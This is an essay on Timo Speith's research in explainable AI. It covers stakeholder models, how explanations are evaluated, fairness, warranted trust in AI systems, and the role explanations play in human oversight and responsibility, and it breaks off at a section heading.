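# Timo Speith on why explanations matter for trust and human oversight of AI

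## Speith's work and his model of how explanations serve different people

Timo Speith is a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Bayreuth in Germany. He works on explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. The university's page *Dr. Timo Speith* lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy, a master's in computer science and doctoral studies in philosophy, all at Saarland University. It describes his current subject as machine ethics and machine explainability for "already available (non-sci-fi) AI systems". His dissertation, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), accordingly uses nursing robots, self-driving buses and automated hiring as examples. In it, machine ethics sets limits on what a system may do, and explanations let people assure themselves that the system's effects are good. Parts of the dissertation rework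 papers he wrote with colleagues, including a 2021 paper that presents a model of stakeholders he uses again in later work.

Several of these papers came out of Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), a project of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists at Saarland University, TU Dortmund University and the University of Bayreuth. Volkswagen Foundation records show a planning grant of €149,900 for April to December 2019 and a full grant of €1,859,990 for May 2021 to May 2024. On the project's website, the researchers ask what society can appropriately want from AI systems and how understanding these systems helps to get it. They expected the answers to differ from case to case, so they aimed for a framework that takes context into account.

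### What an explanation method produces

An AI system is opaque when people cannot tell how it gets from its input to its output. Systems that learn from data are usually opaque. A developer can print out every number inside such a system and still not know why it gave a loan applicant a low score. Some systems, such as small decision trees and short lists of rules, are simple enough for an expert to read directly.

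For the rest, researchers have built explanation methods that extract information from a finished system. Many work from outside the system, changing the input slightly, recording how the output changes, and estimating from this which parts of the input mattered. The explanatory information a person receives may be a list of the factors that most affected an output, a heat map laid over an image, a typical example of each category, or a counterfactual, which is a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change. Local methods deal with one output at a time, while global methods describe how the system behaves overall, usually by approximating it with something simpler.

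### From explanation method to satisfied desideratum

A list of factors is useful only if it helps someone understand something. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues, with Speith as third of eight authors, complained that the field had mostly produced new methods without checking whether they gave anyone, except perhaps developers, what they wanted. They proposed a model of how an explanation should work.

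In Speith's model, an explanation method provides explanatory information about a system. A stakeholder, meaning anyone who operates, builds, deploys, regulates or is affected by the system, engages with this information and comes to understand some aspect of the system better. That understanding then affects how far the stakeholder's desiderata (the things they want from the system, such as fairness, safety or accountability) are satisfied.

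Langer and colleagues care most about the middle link, understanding. Other researchers had treated understanding as one of several benefits of explanations, but in this model explanations produce all their other benefits through it. This claim is testable. If the model is right, a researcher who wants to know why an explanation failed to help should look at what people understood, for example by asking them to predict the system's output for a new case.

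Context affects two links in the chain. Time pressure, workload and prior knowledge influence how well information leads to understanding. Technical detail that helps an expert developer, for example, can confuse a novice. The stakes and the outcome affect whether understanding leads to satisfaction. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanatory information changed people's views of a procedure's fairness only when the result had violated their expectations.

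When a desideratum remains unsatisfied, the researcher works backwards from that result, first checking whether people understood the right thing. If they did not, the researcher checks whether the information was suitable for them. If it was not, the researcher considers whether the method can produce better information or whether a different method is needed.

Speith and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of satisfaction to describe a failure that no change of explanation method can fix. Substantial satisfaction means that the system has the property a stakeholder wants, such as fairness. Epistemic satisfaction means that the stakeholder can tell whether it does. Explanations mainly provide the epistemic kind, because they change what a person knows but not the system itself. A regulator may learn from an explanation that a system violates an ethical principle, but the system will keep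 violating it until somebody redesigns it.

How closely the two kinds of satisfaction go together depends on the desideratum. A user who wants to keep her autonomy when she works with a system's recommendations gains some of it just by understanding them. But a person who comes to understand where a system fails may well trust it less. Langer and colleagues hold that explanatory information can contribute to the epistemic satisfaction of every desideratum. That seems right if the information is accurate, but a person with a misleading explanation is less able to judge a system than someone who knows she has no explanation.

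### Five classes of stakeholder and one hiring decision

The paper sorts stakeholders into five classes adapted from earlier work. Hiring, one of the high-stakes tasks that EIS names, is a convenient example for comparing them.

A company might receive three hundred applications for one post and use an opaque system to score and rank them. A hiring manager then uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The system has learned from the records of earlier applicants, and because those with gaps in employment rarely got the job, it might mark new applicants down for such gaps without anyone at the company knowing.

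| Class | In the hiring example | Typical desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The hiring manager | Usability, well-founded trust |
| Developers | The engineers who built the system | Verification that it works as intended, performance |
| Affected parties | The applicants | Fairness, morally acceptable treatment |
| Deployers | The company's management, which chose the system | Acceptance by staff, legal compliance |
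| Regulators | Lawmakers, ethicists and supervisory bodies | Trustworthiness, accountability |

One person can belong to several classes, and Speith and his co-authors expect each class to contain smaller groups. Novice and expert developers, for example, may want different things.

An applicant whom the manager did not invite wants to know why, whether the grounds were acceptable, and what she can do about it. A counterfactual explanation suits her. It could tell her that without the eighteen-month gap in her CV, she would have ranked 12th instead of 90th. She can then contest the decision, or at least explain the gap next time.

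The manager needs different information because he has to decide this afternoon when to follow the ranking. It helps him to see the score's confidence level and the few factors that moved it, in terms he can compare with the CV in front of him. If he sees that a gap in the CV counted heavily against someone who had been caring for a sick parent, he has a reason to overrule the ranking in her case.

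The developer looks at individual applicants mainly for signs of problems in the system. She wants to know whether it treats irrelevant inputs as relevant and whether the training data contain errors or leave some groups out. To find out, she needs technical detail about many cases, far more than the manager would have time to use.

The regulator asks about applicants as a group: whether gaps count against women more often than against men, whether the system meets the legal standard, and who is answerable if it does not. The applicant's counterfactual doesn't answer these questions because it describes only one case, and the next may be different.

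Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar that Speith attended at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One group there worked through a similar case. The group thought counterfactuals would be most useful to applicants, lists of relevant factors would be most useful to hiring managers and "watchdogs" such as a union or an ethics department, and confidence scores would help everybody. It also noted that explanations of single cases could be used to judge the whole system only if similar applicants received similar explanations and someone collected explanations for a sizeable number of applicants. These pairings of people and explanations are the considered opinion of specialists and were not tested at the seminar.

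Giving all four stakeholders one long document containing everything would raise two difficulties. First, more information does not mean more understanding, as the contrast between expert and novice developers suggests. Second, the stakeholders' interests conflict. An applicant who knows exactly what the system rewards can write her CV to match, and then the ranking no longer picks out suitable people. Langer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Langer in which additional information about an automated selection system made the procedure seem more transparent to participants but lowered their acceptance of it. The company might consider that result a loss even though a regulator would consider it a gain.

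In Speith and Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with Timo Speith*, Speith says one of his core theses is that "the type of explanation required varies significantly depending on the stakeholder". Stakeholders can receive different explanations without each needing a separate technique. The 2021 paper mentions three ways to serve several audiences: combining methods, letting people ask the system for more detail, and having a human expert translate. Regulators will often depend on such an expert, who must first understand the system.

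### Testing an explanation at three points

If explanations work through a chain, testing one link reveals little about the next. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) uses the 2021 model to sort existing tests by whether they measure the explanatory information, the understanding, or the desiderata.

Tests of the information mainly measure fidelity, or whether the explanation reflects what the system really does. If an explanation names the employment gap as the main factor, a tester can remove the gap from the input and see whether the score changes. In other tests, people say whether they find the explanation satisfying or detailed enough. An explanation can pass both kinds of test and still leave the manager unable to say how the system would rank the next applicant.

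Some researchers test understanding by measuring the size of the model, assuming that smaller models are easier to understand. This is unreliable because some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones. Others ask people whether they now understand the system. Speith and Langer also distrust this method, since people may be unwilling to admit confusion or may not notice it. The manager may strongly agree that he understands the ranking but then answer follow-up questions wrongly, which would mean he only thought he understood it. Asking questions with right and wrong answers is a better way to test understanding.

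Even real understanding does not guarantee the desideratum. The manager may know all about the employment gap and still be stuck with an unfair ranking. A test that measures the desideratum directly would reveal this, but it does not replace the other two, because it gives little help in finding out why an explanation failed and can mislead when an explanation seems to succeed. For example, people may trust a system more because the presence of an explanation makes its output look justified, and a questionnaire about trust would record this as a success even if they understood nothing new.

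When Speith and Langer sorted a sample of published tests, they found that those without human participants mostly examined the explanations themselves, and none examined desiderata. They did not claim that the sample was representative, but later work reports something similar. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) says that automatic tests without human participants dominate the field, and cites a review of 381 XAI papers in which only 5% explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation of the methods. It also repeats the complaint that current methods give too much weight to the developers' perspective. Researchers have least often tested the second half of the chain, from understanding to desiderata, which is the half that matters to the applicant.

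### Fairness as a hard case

In his conversation with Steffen, Speith says his focus has recently shifted slightly towards how explanations and fairness intersect. Depending on what one means by fairness, he says, explanations may contribute to it directly, serve only as a debugging tool, or not help at all. He refers to *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024), which extracts seven typical claims about such benefits from 175 articles and attaches serious caveats to them.

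Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues (2024), this time including Speith, distinguish eight fairness desiderata in *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle*. They do not sort the desiderata under Speith's three headings, but most would fit there.

Explanations help directly where fairness consists partly in being informed. One of the paper's eight kinds of fairness, "informational fairness", requires that the applicant receive truthful, understandable and relevant information about how the decision was made, so the explanation is itself what she is owed. Much the same is true of "empowering fairness", her ability to contest a decision or improve her chances next time, although counterfactual explanations may involve changes that a person cannot make, and a company can manipulate them.

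Explanations can help developers find unfairness in the data or in the statistics of the outputs, but developers still have to fix it. An explanation may reveal that the training records contain few women, or that one factor drives a difference between groups. Deck and colleagues warn against reading any such result as a "proof" of fairness. Even if an explanation shows that gender had no influence on the ranking, the ranking can still disadvantage women if it penalizes employment gaps, which are more common among women and can act as a proxy for gender.

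Explanations don't help with some questions, and can even do harm. One such question is which statistical standard of fairness to adopt. Predictive parity requires, roughly, that recommended applicants turn out to be suitable equally often in every group. Equalized odds requires that suitable applicants have the same chance of being recommended in every group, and that unsuitable applicants do too. A system usually cannot meet both standards. The paper's example is COMPAS, software that predicts for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker had tested it for predictive parity, and journalists at ProPublica showed that it failed equalized odds to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Explanations and statistics can reveal such a conflict early, but they cannot settle which standard is right, because that is a moral question. Deck and colleagues also cite evidence that lists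 of important factors may even make human decisions less fair, and note that a company can use explanations to make an unfair system look fair.

The positive part of this result may be due partly to a broad definition. Deck and colleagues count as XAI any information that improves a stakeholder's understanding of a system, including documentation of the training data, outcome statistics and the name of a person to complain to. The regulator in the hiring example needs much of this information. A table of interview rates for men and women would answer one of her main questions, and producing it requires no explanation method in the narrow sense. The broad definition is reasonable for deciding what to tell people, but less useful for deciding whether to invest in the techniques that most XAI researchers develop.

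There is an argument on the other side, for looking inside the system even when the statistics are in order. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still be unfair in its reasoning. Two applicants might get the same score, one for her qualifications and the other through a stereotype that happened to work in her favour. The survey proposes a condition to exclude this:

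P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

Here E(X) is the explanation for applicant X, X_rel stands for the features relevant to the job, and A is a protected attribute such as gender, with a and b as two of its values. The condition requires that, among equally qualified applicants, explanations follow the same distribution whatever the value of the protected attribute. Checking outputs alone could not reveal a violation. The survey also finds that explanation methods applied to a finished system have drawbacks for certifying that the condition holds, so for now it is hard to verify.

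### Where the list of desiderata comes from

The stakeholder model draws on weak evidence about what people want from explanations. Langer and colleagues compiled their table of 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications claiming that XAI is indispensable for satisfying them. Most of these sources assert a benefit without testing it. For fairness, 31 of the 34 sources listed contain no empirical investigation. The assignment of desiderata to stakeholder classes has even weaker support. Where the sources did not name a class, Langer and colleagues made "mostly common-sense" assignments. The table therefore shows what researchers believed people want, rather than what applicants or hiring managers said in a survey.

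Langer and colleagues concede most of this. They write that most sources only claim that these desiderata are relevant, and that different authors may use one term for different things or different terms for the same thing. They also say that someone still has to establish empirically how important each desideratum is to each class, and that some desiderata may turn out to be unjustified. For example, a candidate may want a full explanation of her low score on a selection test, but she may have to go without it if it would let others game the test.

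The classes may also need revision. Deck and colleagues observe that with generative AI the user and the affected party are often the same person, for example when someone asks a chatbot for a historical picture and gets a distorted one.

The objection leaves the chain from method to desideratum intact, since one could replace the list with a better one and keep the chain. But it weakens the claim that explanations do in fact satisfy these desiderata, which needs separate evidence for each desideratum. That evidence is difficult to collect while the terms remain unsettled, and the tests have the same problem as the desiderata. In a talk that Stumpf and colleagues summarise, Speith reported preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, in which he had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating XAI, many of them synonymous or overlapping.

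*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) tries to improve on existing lists, including the one in the 2021 paper. This is partly self-criticism, since Holger Hermanns co-wrote both papers. The authors object that these lists place unlike things side by side. Fidelity is a technical property, trust is a state of mind, and legal compliance is a matter for institutions, and the later ones presuppose the earlier. The authors propose starting with one or two high-level goals in a concrete situation and drawing a graph of what each goal depends on. Researchers then check whether each item in the graph has a clear definition, a formal expression, a working algorithm and a way of measuring success, and treat whatever is missing as a research task.

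The paper applies this method to human oversight and legal audits. For audits, it finds that most of the desired system properties already have their own metrics, but that hardly anyone has worked out how explanations could help demonstrate them. It names fairness as an exception, building on work by Deck and colleagues. The paper acknowledges that the graphs rest on expert judgement, that other experts might draw them differently, and that the method lacks large-scale empirical validation.

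The Dagstuhl group took a more direct approach and sketched an experiment for the hiring case. Each participant would see one of six interface designs and then fill in a questionnaire about the system's fairness. Separate measures would record whether participants found the explanation satisfying and whether they understood it. Stumpf and colleagues expect that paid online participants could play the applicants, but they doubt that anyone except actual hiring managers, who are harder to recruit, could convincingly play the hiring managers.

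## Explanations and warranted trust

Researchers often justify work on explainable AI by saying that explanations make people trust AI systems. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021), Speith and his five co-authors call this the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They cite 68 publications that connect explainability with trust. Some state without qualification that explanations raise trust, while others state, more cautiously, that explanations help people reach an appropriate level of trust. Speith and his co-authors reject the first claim and defend something close to the second.

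Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system completely. The explanation may reveal a fault, in which case trust ought to fall. Or the person may not understand the explanation, or may be unable to use it to judge the system. All three are plausible, because some people start out with very high trust in automation, developers use explanations to find faults, and many explanations are too technical for laypeople. But Kästner and colleagues do not show that these reasons account for the disappointing results in experiments.

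### Experiments on explanations and trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested three amounts of explanation on 103 people taking an online course. Classmates graded each person's essay, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or unreliable graders. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read how the adjustment worked, and a third group received all of this plus the original grades and the adjustments.

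Across all learners, the amount of explanation made no significant difference to trust. It did make a significant difference among learners whose grade was lower than they had expected. On a scale from 0 to 6, these learners' average trust was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the description of the procedure, and 2.77 with all the figures. These averages come from small groups. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well the learner understood the grading, so part of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 may reflect a feeling of understanding.

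Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the quality of the system and of its explanations separately. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive ones, then did so again with the help of a system that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some saw no explanation, some saw highlighted words that had driven the system's verdict, and others saw highlighted words that the researchers had picked at random. The study had 286 valid responses across the nine combinations of accuracy and explanation, or about 32 people in each.

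Explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of the three systems. For the most accurate system they lowered it from 3.0 to 2.7, whether the words were genuine or random. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected human-like reasons and that the system's statistical patterns disappointed them. If so, an explanation can fail in a fourth way, by being accurate but making a system that works well look faulty.

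The participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported. When the most accurate system made a mistake, people abandoned their own correct answer for its wrong one in 6% of the possible cases without an explanation, 17% with random words and 36% with genuine ones. The system erred so rarely that each person had only about one chance to make this switch, and the researchers call the measure ambiguous. Still, people who reported less trust seem to have followed the system's errors more often, which is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

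Even an empty explanation may raise trust. In his interview with Steffen, Speith cites as evidence a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of "placebic" explanations, which offer no real insight into how a system works. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer (not the Langer who works with Speith), which Papenmeier and colleagues summarise. People complied with a request more often when they heard a reason, almost regardless of whether it made sense, but its content began to matter when complying had larger consequences.

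Kästner and colleagues also cite experiments on automated personnel selection, including one on job interviews that Speith co-authored. In these experiments, telling people what a system analyses could raise or lower attitudes such as perceived fairness. In a further study, explanations of automated scheduling did not change how just healthcare workers thought it was. This evidence about trust is indirect, because perceived fairness and justice usually accompany trust but are not the same thing.

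Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, have since pooled 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation between explainability and trust of about 0.2 (the paper reports both 0.196 and 0.194), which means that explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. Results differed between studies far more than chance would explain. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the pooled figure does not show whether the systems deserved the trust they received.

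Newer results are just as mixed. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports average trust of 3.99 when an AI reviewer tied its justifications to specific changes in the code, compared with 3.41 when it gave little or no explanation. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explaining an AI system's verdict or its uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the system. The hypothesis therefore seems false as a general claim, though some explanations raise trust in some settings.

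### Why trustworthiness should come first

How much this matters depends on why someone wants trust. A company may want it to attract customers, whether or not its product is good. A society or legislator wants reliable technology to receive the trust it deserves. Kästner and colleagues think explanations may not give the company what it wants, but remain useful to the legislator because they contribute to trustworthiness.

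Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. In their definition, a system S is trustworthy to a person H in a context C exactly when two conditions hold:

- (a) S works properly in C.
- (b) If H came to believe that S works properly in C, H would be justified in that belief.

They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, but it requires more than meeting a written specification. A hiring system must be fair to work properly, even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. Condition (b) requires only that H would have good reasons for the belief, not that H holds it. A system can therefore be trustworthy to one person but not to another. For example, a new cancer detection system may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works.

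People can also trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. A judge may greatly trust a system that is racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that works very well. Ideally a system would be both trustworthy and trusted, but Speith and his co-authors argue on practical, moral and sustainability grounds that trustworthiness should take priority.

The practical argument is that designers have more control over a system's trustworthiness than over people's trust in it. They can make the system work properly and supply evidence that it does. But trust also depends on advertising, friends' opinions and experience with other systems, which designers can do little to influence.

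The moral argument is based on comparing possible outcomes. People will either distrust an untrustworthy system or trust it by mistake, and the mistake can be disastrous, as with the racist system in court. A trustworthy system will often lead to better outcomes even if people do not trust it. This argument seems right where the main danger is a harmful decision, but it is less clearly right for a medical system that could save lives if doctors were willing to use it, since their distrust would waste most of its value.

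According to the sustainability argument, if a company persuades people to trust a bad system, their trust is likely to collapse when the system fails. If the system is trustworthy, people can adjust their trust to what the system can do, and good experiences may increase that trust over time.

The moral and sustainability arguments depend mostly on condition (a). A system that works properly does less harm and disappoints fewer people, whether or not anyone can know that it works. Explanations mainly help with condition (b), so the case for them needs another reason to care whether people's beliefs about a system are justified.

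### Counting right decisions

In an invented example, a loan officer receives 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, of which 80 are correct. When she rejects a recommendation, she does the opposite, so rejecting a wrong one leads to the right decision.

| What she sees | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74 | 16 | 90 | 78 |
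| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 20 | 98 | 78 |
| Informative explanation | 75 | 5 | 80 | 90 |

With the persuasive explanation, she accepts almost every recommendation. She accepts four more of the correct ones, but she also accepts all the wrong ones, including four she used to reject, so she makes no more right decisions than before. With the informative explanation, she accepts 80 recommendations instead of 90, but her decisions improve because she now rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A bank that measured success by acceptance, or by how much its staff trusted the system, would choose the persuasive explanation.

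Several experiments from 2026 measured both acceptance and accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three quarters also read an explanation that a language model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. This is close to the persuasive row of the table, although the most extreme style did not increase reliance the most.

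Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave participants eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants, who had finished high school, could rarely solve the problems themselves. They accepted 60% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones when they saw only the answer. Adding an explanation that supported the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. When the explanation gave arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of the correct answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

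Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right from wrong answers, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided explanation also increased the share of right judgements, from 54% to 58%, and people who read the model's full reasoning did as well as those who read both sides, at 60%. With 25 people in each group, each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so the fall in acceptance from 54% to 47% could be due to chance. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful more often than the two-sided one (83% against 72%), so someone who chose explanations by popularity would have picked the less useful one.

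*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI systems, gives some idea of what makes an explanation informative. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching of answers by 12%. A person can check specific evidence and counterarguments, but may find nothing to check in a fluent argument for the system's answer.

### From explanation to justified belief

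Kästner and colleagues connect explanations to condition (b) through understanding. An accurate explanation can help a person understand a system, and sufficient understanding gives her reasons for a belief about how well it works. If she then comes to believe that it works properly, her belief is justified. They call this a theoretical point, not an empirical one. Psychologists can find out what people believe and whether they feel justified, but whether a belief would be justified is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge.

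This is true of the step from understanding to justification. But the step from explanation to understanding is at least partly empirical, since no philosophical argument can establish that a particular heat map helps a particular oncologist. That step is also the central link in Speith's stakeholder model, so the experiments do bear on the argument. If people with an explanation are no better at telling good outputs from bad ones, that is some evidence that they have not understood what they needed to. Speith and his co-authors allow for this. They say only that understanding will "often" help, and they ask for research on which explanations justify belief under which conditions.

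Accurate explanations may not be enough either. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) fed corrupted data to a system that forecasts electricity use, and had language models explain its forecasts. The explanations faithfully described which inputs had mattered, but made the bad forecasts sound sensible. Language models acting as judges identified 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one. People might react differently, but the experiment shows how an accurate explanation can hide that a system isn't working properly.

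### Three objections

A person can have good reasons to rely on a system without any explanation. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, discuss Durán and Jongsma's view that people are justified in believing an opaque system's results if a reliable process produces them. Ferrario and Loi add that people should not consider an explainable system more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, tests. Someone who knows a system's test record has a reason to believe it works, so condition (b) can hold without explanations.

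This refutes the claim that trustworthiness requires explanations, but Speith and his co-authors do not make that claim. It also sets a higher standard for explanations. If the loan officer knows that 80% of the recommendations are correct and accepts them all, she makes 80 right decisions, two more than with no explanation or with the persuasive one. An explanation is worth her time only if it helps her make more than 80 right decisions, by showing her which recommendations are wrong. A test record cannot show her that, because it describes the system's average performance. It is also less useful when the system moves to a new setting, or when nobody has tested for something the system needs to work properly, such as fairness.

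Another objection is that a convincing but false explanation could justify a belief that a bad system works. This is possible because Speith and his co-authors, as they say in a footnote, rely on an internalist notion of justification, on which, roughly, whether a belief is justified depends on reasons available from the person's own point of view. The definition can handle this case because the system fails condition (a) and so is not trustworthy, however good the person's reasons seem to her.

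A good system with a false explanation is a harder case. Papenmeier and colleagues paired a 97% accurate system with randomly highlighted words as explanations. Suppose a user takes these words for the system's real reasons, finds them sensible and concludes that it works well. Her belief is true, and on an internalist view it may be justified, so both conditions could hold even though the explanation has nothing to do with why the system works. Speith and his co-authors require accurate explanations in their argument but not in their definition. The definition probably needs a further condition, such as that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This condition comes from Jacovi and colleagues, whose account Ferrario and Loi use. The user's trust would not meet it, because she would have believed the same of a bad system with equally plausible words.

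The last objection is that making a system explainable may reduce its performance. Papenmeier and colleagues repeat the common view that more accurate and complex systems are generally harder to explain. If so, designers could sometimes improve condition (b) only by weakening condition (a). An explanation method that works on a finished system doesn't affect its performance, but the explanations may be inaccurate. Replacing the system with a simpler one avoids that problem, but the simpler system may be less accurate.

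Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose that a simpler lending system gets 76 of 100 recommendations right instead of 80, but the officer understands it well enough to accept 72 of the right ones and reject 12 of the 24 wrong ones. She makes 84 right decisions, four more than if she accepted every recommendation from the more accurate system. If nobody reviews the recommendations, the bank makes four fewer right decisions with the simpler system. These figures are invented too, and a real designer would have to measure them.

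### Trust as relying without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi also disagree with Speith and his co-authors about what trust is. In their account, trusting a system means relying on it with little or no monitoring. Explanations foster trust only if they justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief leads the person to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations do this for a system's user. Tests can establish the system's reliability without explanations, and a user who studies explanations to check individual outputs is monitoring the system more closely.

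They think an explanation given to one person can help someone else to trust. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether an image shows skin cancer. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He looks at a heat map and finds that the system relied on parts of the image far from the lesion, which gives him a good reason to follow his own judgement. The patient can trust the doctor and the system more as a pair, because the doctor does not trust the system completely. Test results for a particular doctor working with a particular system are hard to produce and unlikely to reach patients, so the patient may have to take explainability as a sign that the pair is reliable.

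Ferrario and Loi would say that the loan officer with the informative explanation trusts the system less if she checks more of its recommendations. For Speith and his co-authors, trust is an attitude, and hers may be better founded than before even though she accepts fewer recommendations. The disagreement is partly about words, since both accounts value explanations for helping people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. An advantage of Ferrario and Loi's account is that researchers can observe monitoring, whereas they usually have to infer an attitude from a questionnaire. The account also makes clear that the patient's trust depends on whether the doctor catches more errors with an explanation than without one. Ferrario and Loi argue that this is possible but do not test it. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, the participants, who were not experts, made no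 better decisions with explanations than without.

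## Explanations, human oversight and responsibility

A doctor who checks an AI system's output may catch its errors, and the patient can also hold the doctor responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Speith and three co-authors (Baum, Mantel et al., 2022) argue that a person in this position often needs an explanation to be responsible at all. They consider someone responsible for a decision when it is fitting to praise or blame that person for it. A responsibility gap arises when an AI-supported decision does harm and nobody is responsible for it in this sense.

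Their argument has five steps:

1. When an AI-supported decision does serious moral harm, somebody should be responsible for it.
2. Often nobody will be, unless a human in the loop makes the final decision.
3. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing.
4. Someone who decides with the help of an opaque system is often not in that position without an explanation of its recommendation.
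5. Explanations that give the system's reasons suit this purpose best.

In the paper's example, a human resources manager called Herbert is filling a management post, and April, a Black woman, applies. Herbert would be to blame if he rejected her because of her race and gender, but perhaps nobody would be if a fully automated system ranked her last for the same reason. Baum and colleagues think this is bad because people take more care over a decision when they expect blame for getting it wrong, and because April should be able to demand an apology from someone. A critic might think it enough that someone at the company could state the grounds for the decision and regret it. Baum and colleagues reply that April should also have someone she can fittingly resent, though they concede that this is open to debate.

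It may be hard to blame the developers or whoever bought the system instead, because so many people contribute to such a system that it may be impossible to single anyone out. Even after careful testing, the developers may have been unable to foresee this particular output, and if they built the least biased system possible, they did nothing wrong. In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg prefers a broader, shared responsibility to examine whether the use of AI is just. That might improve the systems, but it would not give April a particular person to blame.

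Herbert is easy to identify if he makes the final decision, but he must also meet the epistemic condition in step 3. If someone flips a light switch and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if he has good reason to think the system is unbiased, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.

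An explanation can put him in that position. If it shows that April's college, hobbies and postcode were decisive, he may recognise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and check how the system ranks similar applicants. This works only if he knows that such details can stand in for race.

### When the manager and the system disagree

Suppose Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among his top three, but the system does not. His reasons are good but not conclusive. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and work experience abroad. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

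| What Herbert sees | What he can work out | What he can responsibly do |
|---|---|---|
| A bare recommendation: April is not in the top three | Only that he and the system disagree | Guess who is right, or look for other evidence |
| A list of factors: her grades, degree and languages lowered her rank | Which facts mattered, but not why strengths counted against her | Check the facts and look for suspicious factors |
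| Reasons: people with this combination of strengths tend to leave soon, which counts against hiring her | What the system relied on and how it counted | Check the pattern, decide how much it matters and defend his decision |

With the list, Herbert might well conclude that the system is broken. Baum and colleagues compare reasons with a counterfactual explanation, which has a similar weakness. In their example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system reports that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert cannot tell whether the bribe only cancels the value of the Yale degree or also counts against April's integrity. He might accept the first and reject the second, since he thinks, rather cynically, that a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. A reason explanation would state which role the bribe played and how much weight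 it had. He could then tell whether he disputes the facts behind the recommendation or their role and weight in it.

Baum and colleagues say that if Herbert has only the recommendation, any decision he makes is arbitrary, so he is not directly responsible for it. This seems too strong. He could interview April as a fourth candidate or ask a colleague to read her application, and if he did neither, one could blame him for guessing. The case shows that an explanation is a good way to resolve the disagreement, but not that it is the only way.

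Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that Herbert could follow whichever has the better track record, himself or the system. They accept this where such a record exists, but records may be equal, and in hiring it is hard to establish who chose well. To the objection that disagreements might be rare, they reply that a system is pointless if Herbert can use it only when it confirms his opinion. Their reply leaves out the time the system saves him in sorting applications, but it holds for decisions where the system could change his mind.

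Another objection is that blaming Herbert excuses developers and companies. The paper replies that they can be responsible too, and that Herbert is well placed to notice and report repeated bias. However, it accepts that a responsibility gap may be acceptable when the stakes are very low, or when a self-driving car is safer than a human driver and has no time to hand over control.

### What an overseer has to understand

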